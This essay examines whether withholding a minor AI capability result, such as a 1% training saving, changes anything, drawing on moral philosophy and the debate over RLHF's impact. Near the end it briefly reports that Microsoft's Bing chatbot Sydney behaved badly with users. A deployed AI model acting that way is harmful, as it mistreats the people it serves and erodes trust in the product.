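# Does Withholding One Small AI Capability Result Make a Difference?

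## What it means for one small result to make a difference

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) usually publish what they find, posting papers to a free online repository before anyone has reviewed them. Some now withhold certain findings, either because they worry about where faster progress in AI leads or because a finding is worth money to their employer. One question within the larger debate about secrecy in science is whether anything turns out differently when a single researcher withholds one modest finding.

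Suppose a university researcher finds a way to train equally good large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with 1% less computing power, or "compute". She doesn't work for a frontier developer, one of the companies that train AI systems at or near the highest level of capability. The saving is worth very little to her because her experiments are small, but it is worth $1 million to a company with a $100 million training run.

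Her finding is a *capability result*, meaning a finding that lets AI systems do more, or do the same with less compute, data or labour. It is also a *minor result*, because the direct gain is small. A company that adopts the change can save the money, or it can use the saved computing time to train a slightly better model, as if it had about 1.01% more compute (1 divided by 0.99). The usual measure for this is *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

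Results of this size do occur. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which announced a coding agent of that name, reported that the agent had found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication. By the company's own figures, this made one heavily used piece of code 23% faster and cut the training time of Gemini, Google's main language model, by 1%. Google could apply the improvement to its own models at once, whether or not anyone outside heard of it, whereas the university researcher's 1% has almost no effect until a frontier developer learns of it.

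*Acceleration* means bringing forward the date at which AI systems reach a given level of capability. If the best models would reach some level on 1 June without her paper and on 31 May with it, the paper accelerates AI by a day. The *counterfactual impact* of publishing is the difference between what happens if she publishes and what happens if she doesn't.

A finding can matter a great deal even when its finder makes little difference, because someone else would soon have found it. Carl Wilhelm Scheele discovered oxygen in 1772, and Joseph Priestley discovered it independently in 1774. *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea*, an essay on the Progress Forum, uses this example to separate an idea's influence on later work from the value of one person's finding it, which depends on how much longer the world would have waited without that person. For oxygen, the wait was about two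 years. The essay contrasts this with Richard Montague's use of tools from logic to study meaning in language, a step that, according to the essay, probably nobody else would have taken for a long time. In *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* (2024), John Wentworth advises researchers who want to make a difference to study discoveries that nobody else was close to. A researcher who hopes to have made no difference would look for signs that others were close to the same result.

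### Four acts that pass for one

*Withholding* means not making a result public, whether or not its finder keeps using it. This covers several different acts, which people often conflate when they argue about secrecy.

She could stay silent and keep using the result, as companies routinely do. The AlphaEvolve agent also found a rule for scheduling work in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide compute. Google had used the rule in production for over a year when Google DeepMind announced it. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (Investing.com, 2025), relaying the Financial Times, reported that the laboratory had put a six-month embargo on certain papers to protect its competitive position. Such silence may slow rivals, but it doesn't slow the company that holds the result, so if that company is in the lead, the frontier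 advances as fast as it would have anyway.

An organization can also withhold results for a very different reason. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to keep very capable AI under control, set out a policy of "nondisclosed-by-default" research in its *2018 Update* (2018). Most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), MIRI worried that open publishing could help bring about an unchecked superintelligent machine. MIRI's staff could still build on what they found, but MIRI trained no frontier models, so its private use of the results sped up AI development far less than Google's does.

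Sharing the result with a few people is riskier than it feels. Conjecture, an AI safety company, worked out the odds in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), which sorts projects into secret (for named individuals), private (for particular groups) and public. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 21%. At 99% each it is 74%, and at 90% it is 4%. These figures assume that people leak independently. On the same assumption, if a researcher tells three colleagues who are each 95% reliable, there is an 86% chance that none of them passes the result on.

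Conjecture presumes that "a new technique that trains networks faster" is hazardous and sets no minimum size, so the 1% change would qualify. The company also considers it hazardous to reveal that it uses, or is even interested in, a published speed-up, because its interest draws attention to the method. Using a method quietly can therefore still draw attention to it, even if nobody leaks the details.

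She could also neither publish the result nor use it. Then nobody's models, including hers, would train faster until someone else found the same gain. For a researcher who runs small experiments, this is nearly the same as using the result without publishing it, but the difference is large for a frontier developer, because most of the effect comes from the developer's own training runs. People who praise a company for "not publishing" may think it has shelved a result that it is using privately.

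The remaining option is to leave the work undone, so that there is no result to withhold. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, suggested that researchers might assess risks at the start of a project and drop some directions or watch them more closely, much as ethics boards vet proposals in medicine. They conceded that this is hard because so much AI research develops general abilities with many uses. A researcher who decides this early has to guess what she would have found. She also saves the months the work would have taken, and may spend them on safety research or on another capability result. Minor results often arrive as by-products of other research. Conjecture, for example, expected its own safety work to produce ways to make AI systems more capable. In such cases, avoiding the 1% change might mean giving up the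 research she set out to do.

Between silence and full publication there are also partial releases, which vary what comes out, when, and to whom.

### Found again, or never missed

*Replaceability* is the degree to which others would supply a contribution if one person did not. The stock example, which the reference site Effective Altruism Concepts takes from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, is a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Someone else would probably have taken the job if the surgeon had not, so the surgeon's own difference is smaller than 100 lives.

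A research result can be replaced by *rediscovery*, when another group independently finds the same result, or by *substitution*, when another group gets the same gain by a different route. Paul Christiano allowed for both in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), where he answered the charge that this research had sped up AI. He had helped to develop RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a method in which people judge a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. He expected that John Schulman, whose team he credited with building ChatGPT, "would pretty obviously do this or something else equally good". He also thought that if people had not adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well. His judgement is informed, but he was assessing the side effects of his own work.

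The transistor is an older but imperfect example of substitution. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built the first one at Bell Labs in 1947, and within months their colleague William Shockley had worked out a quite different design. But Shockley already knew that a transistor was possible, which is a large hint. Nobody can say how long he would have taken if Bardeen and Brattain had hidden their device from him as well.

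One small efficiency gain substitutes for another only if it removes the same waste, so that having both adds nothing, or if engineers found it only because they lacked the other result and went looking for something else. Google's faster matrix multiplication and the university researcher's training change each save 1%, but a developer may be able to use both. If the savings are independent, the run then costs 98.01% of what it did (0.99 × 0.99), and Google's gain has not replaced the researcher's.

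Even if someone else would have found the result, the difference her paper makes depends partly on when they would have found it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled the value of research on problems of unknown difficulty, starting from the premise that work left undone today generally gets done later. A solved problem is useful for as long as people use the answer, so solving it early adds the benefits people get between the early date and the later one. (He allows exceptions, such as breaking a cipher to read a single message.) If another group would publish the 1% change in three months, her paper gives developers three months of slightly cheaper training. A four-year wait would make that four years, unless training methods change in the meantime and the trick stops being useful.

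Three months of slightly cheaper training accelerates the field by much less than three months. A commenter on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a 2023 essay from Conjecture, assumed that capabilities grow exponentially and proposed measuring acceleration by how long the rest of the field would have needed to make the same amount of progress. If the field gains 1% in efficiency quickly, then her 1% can speed up progress by only that short time, even if nobody else ever finds her trick. Converting this to days requires an estimate of how fast the field moves.

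Publishing still has some effect even if others are certain to rediscover the result. In Cotton-Barratt's model, early work also frees the people who would have solved the problem to do something else. Once her paper is out, a developer's engineers can start looking for the next saving instead of that one. He thought this benefit would rarely change the answer by more than a factor of two. His model also assumes that other people's effort does not respond to one's own, and he warned that the assumption could fail in either direction. A paper reporting an easy 1% saving in a neglected area of training might lead other groups to search there, or persuade them that nothing is left to find.

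The effect of withholding a result also depends on who rediscovers it. If a frontier developer finds it next and keeps it private, only that developer benefits, whereas publication would have let its competitors use it too. This difference exists even if the leading model improves just as fast in both cases.

### Why delay might be wanted, or not

People who favour delay want more time to make AI systems safe. The research may take years, and progress in capabilities leaves less time for it. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* describes the first "lethal" AI system as a hard deadline for solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Any acceleration moves that deadline closer. Whittlestone and Ovadya argued more modestly that delay helps if it gives people time to build defences against misuse, as already happens in computer security.

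Others count delay as a loss, because the benefits of AI also arrive later. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) argued for preventing threats from AI both because of the harm itself and because that harm would delay beneficial uses. Their examples of such uses included digital assistants for nurses and doctors, drones for disaster relief and, further off, much faster scientific research.

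Both views have some appeal. Anthropic, a frontier developer, opened its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) by saying that AI might have an impact comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions and that its founders were not confident it would go well. But whichever view someone favors, it is worth knowing whether withholding a 1% saving causes any appreciable delay.

### Three views of the 1% change

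One view is that all acceleration counts, because the researcher's paper would bring dangerous systems nearer by some amount and the effects of many such papers add up. Another is that someone else will produce the result, so withholding it changes little except who gets the credit. A third is that a person or company that holds back loses influence over what others do, leaving more of it to less careful parties.

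The first two views disagree mainly about how large the difference is. Someone who holds the third can grant that withholding a result delays others a little and still think it does more harm than good. Whittlestone and Ovadya suspected that most disagreements over publication stem from specific beliefs like these, more than from a basic difference in how much people value openness. One belief they singled out concerns whether restricting release works at all, given that another sufficiently motivated group may develop and release the same thing.

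How much difference it makes to withhold a minor result depends largely on how often other people find what one person withholds. It also depends on how widely the result would have spread if published, since a paper that no frontier developer reads does very little to speed up AI progress. The size of the effect matters too, because even a result that everyone adopts and nobody else would have found might speed up progress by only hours.

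Withholding results can also do harm. Whittlestone and Ovadya feared that less openness would leave control over AI with a few wealthy research groups and nations. Conjecture acknowledged a more everyday drawback in the same policy that tells staff to keep faster training methods secret. It informally estimated that 99% of ideas are material for other people's thinking, and that all of their value comes from sharing them.

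## The view that every increment of acceleration counts

The strictest advice for someone with a 1% saving comes from alignment researcher Tamsin Leake's 2024 post, *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*. Leake asked people who worry about AI to discuss their ideas only in private with alignment researchers they trust, or to keep the ideas to themselves if they don't know any.

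### Direction before size

Leake describes a race between people trying to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, and alignment researchers trying to work out how to align one. Leake thinks the alignment researchers have the harder job, fewer people and less money. They can take as long as they need, provided they finish first. A paper can therefore help alignment and still do harm. If it saves alignment researchers a week and the builders a month, the builders gain three weeks on them.

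Leake rejected the usual excuse for publishing that a result is too small to matter, arguing that helping the builders a little is still bad because the overall risk of catastrophe "depends, among other things, on many small impacts". Leake also rejected the excuse that the ship has sailed once an idea is public, because publicity comes in degrees: "If a ship has 85% sailed, let's not bring that up to 87% sailed."

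Leake would keep quiet even if nobody else did, on the grounds that "my very small impact is still in the right direction". This argument is simple to apply because the researcher only needs to judge which side her 1% helps more, without estimating how much it would speed anything up.

In the comments on the post, Leake took a milder position, saying the aim was to get people to weigh up whether to publish, since many were doing so badly or not at all. Asked what was safe to publish, Leake named decision theory and research on what goals an AI should have, but worried that an irresponsible company could misuse even some of that work. A faster way to train language models is very far from either topic.

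### Each advance as a roll of the dice

Conjecture had made a related case a year earlier, in *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*. It argued to people who put the chance of catastrophe from unaligned AGI above 10% that "speeding up public progress towards AGI is obviously bad". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Conjecture wrote that each time capabilities improve before anyone has solved alignment, "we roll a die to see if we get catastrophic results", and each improvement weights the die more heavily against us. Its reason was that developers have no theory for determining which capabilities are safe in which model. A technique that is harmless in GPT-3 may be harmful in GPT-4, and if developers learn of it early, they will build it into later models from the start.

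Small risks do add up when repeated, which supports this view. If each of 100 advances independently carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.999 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 90.5%, which leaves a 9.5% chance of catastrophe. (The 0.1% is invented, and nobody knows the real figure.) Conjecture gave GPT-5 as an example of a system that might turn out not to be enough for a catastrophe, and OpenAI has since released it without one. But a run of safe releases doesn't prove much, because even if each release carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, there would be about a 90% chance of getting through ten of them safely.

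The dice comparison is misleading in one way, because withholding a result removes a roll only if nobody ever makes that advance. If someone makes it later, the roll still happens, and the delay helps only if people have improved the odds in the meantime.

Suppose that each extra year of preparation would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. A day's delay would then lower it by about 1 in 36,500, which, with eight billion people alive, means roughly 219,000 fewer expected deaths. An hour's delay would avert about 9,000. The one percentage point is invented, but if it were a hundred times smaller, a day's delay would still avert about 2,200 expected deaths. The best reason I can construct for taking a small acceleration seriously is that extinction would be so harmful that even a tiny change in its probability matters.

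Conjecture added that early steps compound. It drew progress as an exponential curve and showed a small early push bringing the date of the first "lethal" AGI much closer. A commenter objected that the push in the graph was not small, since it equalled what everyone else would achieve in a third to a half of the time remaining. Conjecture replied that the graph was only an illustration and offered another, in which a discovery attracts $2 billion of extra investment now. Compounding at 20% a year, that investment adds about $12.4 billion after ten years.

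The commenter's argument was stronger, at least for exponential growth. If capabilities double at regular intervals, a 1% saving makes every later capability level arrive earlier by about 1.4% of one doubling time, whether the saving comes early or late. The extra $2 billion grows sixfold in ten years, but the total it adds to also grows sixfold, so the proportional gain stays the same.

Early steps matter more if progress feeds on itself strongly enough that the growth rate rises with capabilities. In the simplest model of that kind, a 1% boost brings the end date forward by about 1% of the time left, so a boost with ten years to go moves the date ten times as far as one with a year to go. Another commenter suggested that Conjecture's claim might hold in a model like this, but nobody in the discussion worked one out.

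Conjecture also warned that if every alignment researcher excused their own small contribution, "their marginal accelerations would quickly add up". Small gains do add up, since a hundred independent savings of 1% cut the cost of a training run to 37% of what it was, which is like having 2.7 times as much compute. It is harder to say what this means for any one of the hundred researchers, and moral philosophers have argued about such questions for decades.

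### One bean from every plate

The philosopher Jonathan Glover began his essay on this problem, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he doesn't.

Glover distinguished two excuses that sound similar. The weapons scientist claims that his choice makes no difference at all, while someone who gives nothing to famine relief because the gift would be so small claims only that the difference is too small to matter. The researcher with the 1% saving could say either "Google will find it anyway" or "it's only 1%", but Leake's point about direction is a reply only to the second.

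A benefit can seem small only because it is compared with a much larger problem. A gift that saves one life looks trivial beside a famine, but saving a life is a large benefit by any other standard. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes on the essay, uses Glover's term "size illusion" for this mistake. Similarly, a day's delay looks trivial beside decades of AI development.

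In other cases the individual effect is tiny, and Glover thought it important to know what kind of threshold is involved. An election has an absolute threshold, so a vote that neither makes nor breaks a tie doesn't affect who wins. If one candidate has 1,000 votes, the other loses with 999 and wins with 1,001. In a power shortage, by contrast, every extra heater makes the blackout a little longer, though nobody could notice the difference. One household's heater may leave the whole community without power for an extra hundredth of a second.

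Glover's best-known example shows the problem with counting effects too small to notice as zero. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. A week later the bandits return with moral doubts. Each plate holds 100 beans, and this time each bandit takes one bean from every plate. Every bandit still eats 100 beans and every villager still goes hungry, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any villager.

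Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the harm, so if it takes a hundred such acts to make a noticeable difference, each act does a hundredth of that harm. He called this the principle of divisibility. He was less sure about someone who runs the only heater in the country and knows the total will never reach a noticeable level, but he was inclined to count the harm in that case as zero. Leake is stricter and holds that no amount is too small to count.

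A 1% saving resembles the heater, because savings accumulate gradually. The catastrophe that Leake and Conjecture fear is more like an election, since it either happens or doesn't. Glover's fractions therefore describe the researcher's contribution to cheaper training fairly well, but they don't measure her contribution to the risk of catastrophe.

In "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit agreed that imperceptible harms can count but rejected the idea that a person's effect is an equal share of what a group does. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, gave an example of the kind Parfit used. Five people together save 25 lives, although four of them could have done it alone. Dividing the total equally would credit each person with five lives, so the fifth person seems to do better by staying than by leaving to save somebody else,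 even though staying saves no additional lives. Similarly, if five groups publish the same training trick, each can claim a fifth of the resulting acceleration, but there would have been just as much acceleration if one group had withheld it.

Parfit also considered judging acts by what a whole group does together. Conjecture's warning about every alignment researcher taking the same stance relies on a similar idea. Kagan doubted that a group's duty passes to its members in any clear way. Glover also doubted the value of asking "what if everyone did that?". Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argued that the answer depends on how one describes the act. If the description includes what other people will do anyway, the question has the same answer as asking about one's own act alone. Leaving those facts out can be disastrous, as when one country disarms because the world would be safer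 if all countries did.

Glover thought the weapons scientist should consider side effects instead. If he turned down the job, he could do useful research. Refusing on principle might also influence his colleagues, whereas a rival who failed to get the job would only complain about the job market. The point about influence applies poorly to a researcher who withholds a result, because nobody sees her do it. She can set an example only by talking about it, which may reveal that there is something to find.

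### A small chance of a large harm

Shelly Kagan wanted to show, without appealing to shares or groups, that an individual act can matter. His main example is buying a chicken at a supermarket. He assumes that the chicken's suffering on a factory farm outweighs the pleasure of eating it. But the chicken on the shelf is already dead, and the butcher won't notice one sale more or less.

The butcher does notice larger numbers. Suppose he orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases then change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order. A shopper who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, so the expected harm is one chicken's suffering, the same as if the butcher replaced each bird as it sold.

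The result doesn't depend on the number 25. If an act has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a harm of size 1,000, the expected harm is 1. The same holds for any number, as long as the harm grows in exact proportion as the chance shrinks. *Consequentialism and individual impact* (2011), a blog post on Kagan's paper, mentions an earlier name for such cases, "chunky impacts".

Kagan then corrected his own story. If shoppers buy 67 chickens in a day, the butcher orders two crates, and he would have ordered two for 66 as well. Even the person who bought the fiftieth chicken made no difference, because the next customer would have taken her place. A purchase makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, in which case every shopper that day could have prevented an order by staying away. Someone who knows nothing about the total still has a 1 in 25 chance of making a difference,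 so the expected harm is the same.

The result changes for someone who knows the total. Kagan imagined a caller who proves to a shopper that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day. The shopper's purchase would bring the total to 67 and trigger nothing, so Kagan accepted that its expected harm is zero. He thought such knowledge was rare.

Kagan also addressed harms that seem to have no trigger. He adapted an example of Parfit's in which a thousand people each control one switch on a torture machine. Each switch raises the current too little for the victim to feel, but all thousand together cause agony. Kagan argued that such a case is impossible. The victim would say "no" when asked about pain with no switches on and "yes" with a thousand on, so the answer must change somewhere in between, and at that point one switch makes a perceptible difference. If he is right, every such case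 involves a threshold and the multiplication works in all of them. Julia Nefsky has disputed this step, but her objection matters less for catastrophic AI than for torture, because extinction has a clear threshold even if pain does not.

### Where the multiplication fails

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, Mark Budolfson (2018) accepted that thresholds exist but rejected the other half of Kagan's argument, that the chance of reaching one is usually 1 in T, where T is the number of acts per threshold.

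His example is Richard, who sells paper T-shirts online. Richard prints 20,000 shirts every month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. He loses almost no money on the leftovers, because a neighbour buys them as stove fuel for close to what they cost to make. If sales ever pass 18,000, Richard will print 25,000 shirts the next month, which is 5,000 more than usual. For one purchase to cause one extra shirt on average, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of pushing sales past 18,000. Since sales have never come near that number, the real chance is far smaller, and the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero.

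Budolfson argued that real supply chains have similar slack. Some meat always expires in storage, and ranchers care more about the cost of feed and land than about a tiny change in the price of cattle. The slack can be small, as long as it is reliable. Whether a small change makes a difference depends on how far the current situation is from the tipping point, and people often know something about that.

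Slack changes the result a great deal, as these invented figures for a harm of size 1,000 show:

| What the person knows | Chance of triggering the harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the distance to the threshold | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| A reliable buffer keeps the threshold far away | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| The threshold lies somewhere in the next ten acts | 1 in 10 | 100 |

The last line means that Budolfson's point is not a general excuse, because a single act near a threshold does more expected harm than Kagan's simple average.

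Slack in a company's schedule could absorb the time the researcher saves. Suppose a developer launches models every 90 days, and her trick shortens a 100-day training run by a day. If the run is equally likely to finish on any day between launches, there is a 1 in 90 chance that the saved day moves the model's launch forward by 90 days, so the expected gain is one day. But if the developer always leaves two weeks to spare before a launch, the saved day almost never changes the date.

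The compute that the trick frees is less likely to go unused. Budolfson used electricity as an example of slack, since turning off the lights in one house has no measurable effect on what power stations produce. Glover's heater made a difference because the town was short of power and had no slack. A developer that always has another experiment waiting for computer time also has no slack, so it would use the freed compute.

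Rudolf Mösenbacher's *Können Konsequenzialisten mit Überdeterminiertheit umgehen?* distinguishes thresholds that recur from those that occur only once. A butcher reaches a new threshold every 25 chickens, so a shopper is never far from the next one. Leake's race between alignment research and dangerous AI has only one threshold, the finish line. If the researcher's paper brings dangerous AI forward by a day, it changes the outcome only if alignment researchers would have finished during that day.

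If their finishing date is equally likely to fall on any day of a century, the chance that it falls on the day in question is about 1 in 36,500, which matches the earlier assumption of one percentage point a year. If they are certain to finish within the year around the deadline, the chance is about 1 in 365, a hundred times higher. If they are decades behind or have already finished, it is close to zero. Whether a day matters therefore depends on how close the race is, but Leake appeals to the direction of the effect without addressing its size.

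Allan Gibbard, whom Budolfson quotes, made an argument that limits the use of slack as an excuse. The total effect of many acts is the sum of what each act adds to the effects of those before it, so if the total is calamitous, at least one act must have done harm. If a hundred training tricks together bring dangerous AI a year closer, at least one of them must have had an effect, although the argument doesn't show which.

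In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky argues that judging personal greenhouse gas emissions by their expected harm implies either no duty to cut them or an implausibly strict one. Leake's rule is too strict in the same way. If no help to capabilities is small enough to ignore, the researcher should also avoid teaching a machine learning class or answering a colleague's question about training. One reader similarly told Leake that a limit of zero would leave people unable to talk about AI in a group at all.

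### From a harmful effect to silence

Even if publishing the 1% saving would do some harm, she shouldn't necessarily withhold it. If publication has no benefits, any harm is enough to rule it out, and Leake is right that the size doesn't matter. If publication has a benefit, the size of the harm does matter, because a slightly larger benefit may outweigh a tiny harm. Leake accepted this when defending the post, but held that AI research almost never helps alignment more than capabilities. The claim that size is irrelevant therefore depends on a factual claim about the benefits of published research.

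The factual claim is plausible for a pure efficiency trick. The researcher's result makes training cheaper for everybody, and frontier developers train far more than alignment researchers do. One of Leake's critics in the discussion thought that most safety research does little for capabilities, because ideas are easy to come by and knowledge of which ones work is scarce. That critic still asked people with a tested training improvement to reconsider publishing it.

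The claim is weaker for research that aims at safety and speeds up capabilities by accident. A commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* proposed estimating this harm, relative to the value of the safety work, by multiplying three guesses: the share of AI researchers who work on preventing catastrophe (1% to 10%), how much they advance capabilities compared with working on capabilities directly (10%), and how much worse a month of faster capabilities is than a month of lost safety research (about ten times). The product is 1% to 10%, so by this estimate the harm cancels only a small part of the benefit.

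These numbers are guesses, and the commenter thought many people in AI safety would put the middle one at 100% or higher. At 100%, the harm is between a tenth of the benefit and all of it. Leake's position is, in effect, that the harm is usually larger than the benefit. That may be true, but it needs an argument based on estimates like these.

Some people also doubt that speeding up AI is clearly harmful. They point to *overhang*, a gap between what is already possible and what people are doing, which can later close quickly. If developers leave easy improvements unused, AI progresses more slowly for a while and then faster once they catch up. One commenter thought it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring later milestones forward by only half a year. The world would lose a year of preparation now and get half a year back later. If time close to the arrival of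 dangerous AI is twice as useful for safety work, the loss and the gain cancel out.

The commenter thought that faster progress had probably changed from good to bad around the time of GPT-3, and Conjecture replied that it would put the change at about GPT-2. Both thought that acceleration was bad by 2023. But if acceleration can be good at one stage of the field and bad at another, a researcher can't judge it once and apply the answer to every later result.

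Conjecture responded to such arguments by demanding much stronger evidence from anyone who wants to accelerate. Investors and journals reward capability work, so people will find reasons for it more easily than reasons against it. One group can also go ahead without asking the others, so the most optimistic group tends to decide for everyone. A critic who had worked on alignment at Google DeepMind replied that social pressure there pushed people towards safety instead. According to Pomona College's notes, Glover similarly warned that people who accept that a wrong is fine when it makes no difference will talk themselves into terrible behaviour.

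Conjecture explained in the discussion that its demand was aimed mainly at people who speed up AI on purpose in the hope of making it safer. A researcher who finds a 1% saving by accident is in a different position, though she too has something to gain from believing that publication is harmless.

The enormous stakes don't settle the comparison either, because they multiply the benefits of publishing as well as the harms. If her paper helped safety research enough to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 36,500, it would cancel the harm of the day's acceleration. Acceleration would also bring AI's benefits sooner. About 170,000 people die every day, and if advanced AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, getting it a day sooner would save about 85,000 lives, compared with the 219,000 in the earlier example. If the invented figure of one percentage point were ten times smaller, that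 comparison would reverse. Anyone who also counts the future generations lost to extinction will strongly favor delay.

The researcher can sometimes avoid the trade-off. If her saving came out of a safety project, she may be able to publish the safety findings and leave out the training change. The value of the safety work is a reason to publish the training change only if other people need it to check or use those findings.

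## The view that someone else will supply the result

Researchers who doubt that withholding a result makes a difference usually argue that someone else would soon have found it. The most detailed public argument about this concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a far larger result than a 1% saving. In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and its predictions guide the first model's training.

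After its first round of training, a language model only continues text. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* describes a model given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Further training teaches models to answer the question, and the book credits RLHF with making ChatGPT's answers more direct and conversational.

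*Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* names Paul Christiano as first author of the 2017 paper on RLHF, which he worked on at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He wanted to get to harder alignment problems, and the techniques he had in mind for them all required models that could learn from expensive human judgements. His colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018 to apply RLHF to language models, and it finished its first project in 2019. Irving later left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the team, which improved the method until it seemed ready for use in products.

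OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and some people who worried about AI blamed this research for its success.

### Christiano's defence

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2023, Christiano argued that RLHF did not yet matter much to AI companies' revenue. This was because imitation learning, in which a model copies good example answers, worked nearly as well, and cruder fixes could deal with many obvious problems. He said RLHF would matter more over time, but by then it would be "increasingly overdetermined that people would have done it".

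An outcome is *overdetermined* when several causes are each enough to bring it about, so removing one doesn't prevent it. Suppose each company that could profit from a technique has a 10% chance of finding it in a given year, independently of the others. With three such companies, the chance that at least one finds it within a year is 27%, and the average wait is 3.7 years. With twenty companies, the chance is 88%, and the average wait is a little over a year. As a technique becomes more valuable, more companies look for it, so any one discoverer makes less difference.

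This calculation fails if the companies all make the same mistake. Christiano wrote in the same post that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. Twenty companies that believe this are no more likely to try it than three. He also said, based on conversations at OpenAI before he started, that it was never remotely plausible that nobody would think of using reinforcement learning on language models. These statements are compatible because people may dismiss a method while models are weak and adopt it once it becomes useful. Together they suggest that others would have used the method eventually, but not that they were about to.

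Second, Christiano expected safety research in general to contribute only a small part of total capabilities progress, because safety researchers are a small fraction of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. Extra effort also brings diminishing returns when many people are already working.

To illustrate how these factors combine with invented numbers, suppose that 100 safety researchers join a field of 10,000, and that progress is proportional to the square root of the number of people working on it. If the newcomers worked on capabilities full time, the field would have 1% more people and make about 0.5% more progress. If they contributed a tenth as much to capabilities because they were trying to do something else, progress would increase by about 0.05%.

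One commenter objected that most people in machine learning aren't trying to build AGI and that capabilities are easier to advance than alignment. Christiano replied that the ease of advancing capabilities doesn't affect the comparison, because capability researchers benefit from it too. He was right about that, but the first objection is still valid. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 do work that brings AGI closer, the 100 safety researchers add 10% to that group.

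An average for the whole field is also weak evidence about one unusually important result. Christiano accepted that the details of a case could overturn his general expectation, and his critics thought RLHF was such a case.

### Habryka's reply

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered in the comments that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He counted a year and a half between the two releases and said that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system in that time. The exception was Anthropic, which he didn't think should count because many of its staff came from OpenAI.

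Habryka underestimated the gap. OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, so it was nearly two and a half years, which helps his case. DeepMind was also using RLHF by early 2023, but Irving had moved there from OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who had persuaded Christiano to use feedback from real people in the first project, had left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. So DeepMind's and Anthropic's use of RLHF is poor evidence that anyone would have discovered it independently.

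The 2017 paper was public throughout this period, so the other laboratories didn't need to discover anything. They still didn't use RLHF, which suggests they would have taken even longer without the paper, as Habryka thought. But this delay alone doesn't show whether he was right, because it also fits Christiano's view that RLHF wasn't yet worth much commercially and that companies would have developed it once it was.

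Christiano claimed that John Schulman would have done equally good work without him. Habryka was unconvinced, because Schulman was also motivated by safety. He guessed that Schulman wouldn't have worked on RLHF if Christiano had argued forcefully that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this, saying that Schulman wanted to make useful things.

Habryka's objection is good because people who share a researcher's worries may also choose to withhold the result. If the same argument would persuade both her and her most likely replacement to stay silent, she can't be certain that the replacement will supply it. The objection matters less for a 1% saving in training costs, since frontier developers pay engineers to find such savings, and few of those engineers are likely to withhold them.

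### How good was the next best method?

Christiano also thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations. In his view it succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, and because people hadn't noticed how good the underlying models had become.

Comparing two earlier OpenAI models provided a rough test. The company trained text-davinci-002 to imitate examples of good output, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. In direct comparisons Christiano had seen, text-davinci-003 was better by a real but modest amount. One commenter who used the models most days noticed a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002 and a much less clear one from 002 to 003. Another found 002 unimpressive in small tests of conversation and thought ChatGPT was much better on the day it came out.

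The comparison wasn't a clean test, since OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models. According to another commenter, OpenAI had also used human feedback on the older model, training it on the outputs that human reviewers rated highest. Some people would call that RLHF too. If RLHF is defined narrowly enough to exclude this method, the older model shows that a substitute already existed. Otherwise, the comparison shows only that two versions of RLHF performed similarly, which is little evidence about what would have happened without RLHF.

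Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, soon provided another comparison. It behaved so badly that one commenter called it "economically unviable". Some commenters guessed that Microsoft had used supervised training, which means imitating good examples, instead of RLHF. If so, the next best method was much worse for a product that hostile users would try to provoke. But another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained Sydney poorly, noting that it repeated itself in ways that 002 did not. I wouldn't put much weight on this comparison without knowing how Microsoft trained Sydney.

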